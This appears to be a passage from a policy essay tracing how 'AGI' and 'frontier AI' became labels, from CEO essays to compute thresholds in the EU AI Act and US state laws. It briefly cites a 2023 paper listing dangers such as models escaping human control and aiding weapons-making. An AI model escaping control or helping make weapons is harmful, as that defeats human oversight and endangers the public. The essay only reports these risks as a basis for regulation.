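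The best candidate for clinching is the 2019 agreement in which OpenAI and its main funder, Microsoft, first used the label to divide up rights. The agreement also gave OpenAI a protected space, since Microsoft's money let OpenAI put off building a product. But it bound only two companies, and they had not settled what the word meant. Seven years later they seem to have removed the word from the terms that mattered most. The American nanotechnology initiative of 2000 gave a whole field a shared name and a budget, and no single event has done that for AGI.

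### Two essays by chief executives

Companies also make the promise directly to the public. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI (about a thousand words) and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic (about ten thousand). Barkett reads them closely for what they include, what they leave out and how they deal with risk. The analysis uses the concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries", an STS term for shared visions of a desirable future that institutions support and perform in public.

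Barkett finds four moves in both essays. First, the writers distance themselves from prophecy but still make prophecies. Amodei, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then foresees a doubled human lifespan and the cure of most mental illness. Second, they make AGI look like the next step in history, as when Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages before the "Intelligence Age". Third, they admit risks but do not change their forecasts to account for them. Fourth, they make companies like their own seem necessary to the future they describe, while leaving out competitors, revenue and investors.

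Barkett expected the two companies' leaders to tell different stories, because the companies compete and approach risk differently. The similarity suggests to Barkett that this kind of writing comes from the companies' position as well as the leaders' personalities or strategies. Two essays are little evidence for that, as Barkett partly concedes. The companies may have imitated each other, there is no comparable company to contrast them with, and the method cannot show whether readers were persuaded. Public officials have written similarly in the subtitle of the American nanotechnology plan, where the phrase "Next Industrial Revolution" presents a funding decision as the next stage of history.

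The paper is also difficult to use as evidence about the label, because Amodei's essay says that he dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI". This matters little for Barkett, because an imaginary is a vision and can survive a change of words, but an umbrella term cannot, because the shared name is what holds the different activities together. The essays are therefore better evidence that the two companies share a promise than that they share a label.

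### Whether AGI should guide research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as their guiding aim, and describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. In the first, the illusion of consensus, people who share the word assume that they share a goal. This is close to Rip and Voß's black-boxing. Rip and Voß treat black-boxing as part of how a label works, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to discuss their disagreement openly.

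Other traps concern the quality of research. If the goal is unspecified, a researcher can present almost any result as progress towards it, and critics cannot say what would count against the claim. "General" may mean that a system does many tasks, accepts many kinds of data or handles unfamiliar situations, and in most papers researchers do not say which they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that definitions of AGI contain unstated judgements about which abilities are valuable.

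Their "goal lottery" trap is the most relevant to funding. It occurs when luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal with too little scientific or social merit. One of their examples is OpenAI's charter, which measures progress by economic value. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people.

Defenders of AGI can reply that a vague goal may still coordinate research, and that researchers can make it measurable as they go. There is some evidence for this in the single definition proposed by Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio (a pioneer of neural networks), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Gary Marcus (a well-known critic of language models). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses another attempt, the "Levels of AGI" proposed by Morris and colleagues, which separates how well a system performs from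 how many tasks it can do.

The technology's record also supports the defenders. Companies that aimed for generality built models that now handle many tasks, which Hirsch-Kreinsen's German experts had not expected. Generality was evidently a good research goal, although this does not show that anyone needed the term "AGI" to pursue it.

Measuring AGI addresses only part of the criticism. A score makes one definition testable but is no reason to prefer it to the others, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that psychologists also disagree about what intelligence is. They also fear that any popular test will lead researchers to chase high scores. A percentage may strengthen the impression that AGI is a definite thing at the end of the scale, which is close to Suchman's complaint about "AI". If the field does need one unifying goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting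 human beings", but this is even vaguer than AGI, and their case for several specific goals is stronger.

### Why AGI did not share Drexler's fate

AGI and Drexler's programme of molecular manufacturing once had many of the same enthusiasts. Mainstream scientists and officials excluded Drexler's programme after "nanotechnology" had won public money, whereas AGI moved from the margins to the centre of the AI industry, where companies made it their mission. This comparison does not appear in any of the sources discussed here.

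One likely reason is the source of the funding. Officials who answered to Congress had cause to fear public alarm about self-replicating machines, while investors could accept a frightening technology if it might be extremely profitable. Another reason is that chemists and materials scientists wanted the word "nanotechnology" for their own work and had to take it from Drexler. AI researchers already had a name that attracted funding, so they could ignore "AGI" without losing anything. The companies pursuing AGI also built systems that people used, whereas Drexler had no assembler to show. This difference may matter more than the source of the funding, since investors would probably have lost patience with a vision that produced nothing.

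The label is less secure than the programme. Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) still gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but uses the term only twice. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question". AI companies may stop saying "AGI" while still trying to build it, the reverse of what American officials did with "nanotechnology".

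## "Frontier AI" as a label that became a regulatory category

Companies hope to build AGI, but it doesn't exist yet, so regulators can't inspect it. "Frontier AI" refers to models that exist or soon will, which makes it easier to write into law. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich traced the phrase through dictionaries, newspapers and academic journals in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public from shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park.

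Nerlich searched news reports from 2006 onwards and found the phrase "frontier AI" only from about 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018 China Daily reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, had promised the country would train experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Nerlich also found nine articles containing "frontier AI" in Scopus, a database of academic articles. The first was a 2019 paper on medicine by Chinese researchers. Another Chinese paper from that year, on finance, counted expert systems among the "frontier artificial intelligence technologies", although they had disappointed German companies decades earlier.

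In these examples, "frontier" just meant "advanced". Nobody was using the phrase to bargain over money or rules, so it was not yet an umbrella term in Rip and Voß's sense.

### A definition by danger

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave the phrase a new meaning. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The dangers the paper described included powerful cyberattacks, models helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, and models escaping human control.

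"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) gives three reasons for regulating frontier AI models separately. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting them, safeguards against misuse are unreliable, and a model can spread quickly once others have copies. The paper proposes safety standards, reports to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly licences.

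The definition depends on the word "could". Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no general model then in use appeared that dangerous, but that regulators should assume the next generation might be. They also left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted laws should deal with them. One such system was a drug-discovery program that researchers had already used to identify over 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons.

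Some of them preferred instead to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, because a regulator could then apply the term without first judging how dangerous a model was. They conceded that their wording was too imprecise for regulation and called frontier AI "a dynamic category", since a model might stop qualifying as society's defences improved. An appendix discusses a simpler test based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, with 10²⁶ FLOP as an example threshold.

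Companies and governments took up the word within weeks. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. The forum was supposed to promote safety, but it defined frontier models only as large models more capable than the best existing ones. In April the British government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it explained the new term in almost the same words as a blog post by Anderljung and two colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

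### Was Bletchley a clinching event?

The government also put the label at the centre of its summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, where it hoped to reach "a global consensus on the risks of Frontier AI". Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

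The Bletchley summit resembles clinching in that companies, researchers and governments all came and discussed "frontier AI", but the British government had already adopted the term, and other signatories of the summit's declaration kept their own vocabulary. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which called such models "dual-use foundation models". The EU's legislators chose "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Britain soon dropped "frontier" from the name of its taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

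The governments at Bletchley agreed that the most capable models needed attention, but not on what to call them. California later put "frontier" into a statute, in September 2025, and other states followed, which settled the name in the United States, where most of the companies are based. California's statute is therefore a better candidate for clinching than the summit, at least in that country.

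### Who gave the label its meaning

Two weeks before the summit, Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar who was due to take part, wrote that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He added that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in Anderljung and colleagues' paper, which had "a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", and he understood that the phrase was older.

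Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the coinage, since Nerlich found uses from five years earlier. He was also right about the list of authors, since four of the 24 give OpenAI as an affiliation and four more give Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm. Still, three of the six main authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and OpenAI published the paper on its website at the same time. The industry did not invent the phrase or define it alone, but it played a large part in shaping its present meaning.

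Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting rules may favour the industry, because regulators need expertise that private companies often hold. They recommended detailed consultation with academics and civil society before any government acted on their proposals. They thanked several people for feedback, including Tom Kalil, presumably the White House official who had campaigned for the American nanotechnology initiative.

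### Objections to the word and to the priority

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier object to the frontier metaphor in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024). The historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued in 1893 that the western frontier had shaped American self-reliance and government, but historians from the 1980s onwards described the idea of the frontier as a justification for taking land and subjugating the people who lived there.

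Sanders and Schneier think the word "frontier" gives AI companies a similar permission. Gold miners in 1840s California trespassed on public land and were still allowed to stake private claims, and AI companies have trained models on copyrighted material without a tested legal justification. They also think growth at a frontier seems free because other people bear the burden, such as the Kenyan workers who earned little more than a dollar an hour to review violent and sexual material for OpenAI.

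Sanders and Schneier's frontier analogy works better as a criticism of the industry than of the label, because they mostly write about AI in general as a new frontier. In later laws, "frontier" identifies the developers with the most duties, so it does not work as a permission. The word does bring prestige, because a company in the Frontier Model Forum is also advertising its models as among the best. Nerlich compares the term to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because the term can suggest either pioneering work or a threat to human existence.

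Other critics object to what the label leaves out. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that governments convene frontier AI taskforces while warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance fade into "background noise". Stilgoe helped organise a summit fringe event on subjects such as policing, workers' rights and the climate. The complaint has some basis, because the definition excludes narrow systems such as licence plate readers. But Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier regulation to be one part of a wider policy, and also called for urgent action on existing systems.

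The claim that the risks are imaginary has become harder to defend, at least for cyberattacks. In June 2026 President Trump, who generally opposes regulating AI, ordered federal agencies to prioritise their cyber defences within 30 days because of what advanced models could do.

### Compute as a legal test

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the case for a separate regulatory category for frontier models and describes it as one of the few proposals on which industry and government mostly agree. The most advanced models can do many things that nobody predicts before training or notices immediately afterwards, and some of those may be harmful. A law for such models has to define them, because without a definition a company may spend too much on compliance or break the law by accident.

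Compute is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it. But it is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, and a fixed threshold will miss them. Falling prices cause the opposite problem by letting more developers afford a training run above the threshold.

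California tried to address both problems in an earlier bill, SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any others likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance test. They also added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded cheaper models as prices fell. Governor Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

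Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ as an example and said that they had no definite recommendation. Three months later, Biden's executive order used the same number as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write a better definition, though this does not prove that Biden's officials took it from the paper. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number stayed in the Californian bills and then spread to other states. This is a good example of black-boxing, since a legislator in 2026 could adopt 10²⁶ as the established figure without knowing how tentative it had been.

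### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" and sets no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

California's law sets two levels of duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for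 managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

An earlier New York State Senate text defined frontier models partly by a training cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the state then adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, gives the new compute threshold as 10²⁶.

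Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly independent audits. Connecticut uses the same two thresholds in its whistleblower protections (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* lists the starting dates for the three main state laws.

| Law | Model threshold | Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption, as adopted in 2024) | None | Rules for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
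| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (whistleblowers) | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | Ban on retaliation in force since October 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AISMA | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | Mostly starts on 1 January 2027; risk plans and audits in 2028 |

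The EU figure is easier to change because the Commission can amend it without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. This gives some support to Stilgoe's complaint about who sets the agenda, though a company may simply prefer one familiar rule to several different ones. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) objects that a template suited to the largest developers still affects start-ups that build on their models. The effect is likely to be indirect, because under California's definition a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model does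 not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself.

The federal government has gone back to defining the category by danger. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would go further. The draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, possibly including the definitions in the table.

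### One model under several laws

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. The total is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

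The model is at 3.6 times the EU's adopted threshold of 10²⁵, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, whatever the company earns. If the Commission raised the threshold to 5 × 10²⁵, the presumption would no longer apply, though the Commission could still designate the model individually.

The same model reaches only 36% of the American states' threshold, so none of the four state laws treats it as a frontier model. Even a company with billions in revenue would have no duties under California's law because of this model. To exceed the threshold, the company would need to use more than 6.4 × 10²⁵ additional operations on fine-tuning or other training. If its revenue were $200 million, it would then have to publish reports on the model and disclose incidents, but it would not need a plan for catastrophic risks. The federal order might or might not cover the original model, because coverage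 depends on a secret test, not on compute.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was about this size. By late 2026 such a model was well behind the best ones, so the EU's category is wider than "frontier" in the ordinary sense.

### How the label stretches the 2013 concept

Rip and Voß wrote about labels that bring money to research. "Frontier AI" has brought in some public money, including £100 million for the British taskforce, and California's law creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. But private investors were already paying for the models, and the label mainly determines which companies must publish information about them. The models under the label are also fairly similar, unlike the surface physics and sunscreen powders that shared the name "nanotechnology". The dangers vary more, from biological weapons to loss of control, and different specialists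 study them.

The promise attached to the label "frontier AI" is partly a warning. Sustainability research also began with a problem, but frontier AI differs in that the companies warning about it are also building it and hold much of the expertise needed to judge how dangerous it is.

The label has also moved from de facto governance into law. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they noted that the major developers already published "frontier AI frameworks" voluntarily, and made such documents compulsory for large developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for more detailed rules.

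The same speed makes the label hard to define. The European Commission could acknowledge the variety of nanotechnology by writing "nanotechnologies", but a plural does not help define a category whose members change every few months. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations remains above that threshold even after better models overtake it. California's legislators also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and might then require a further law.
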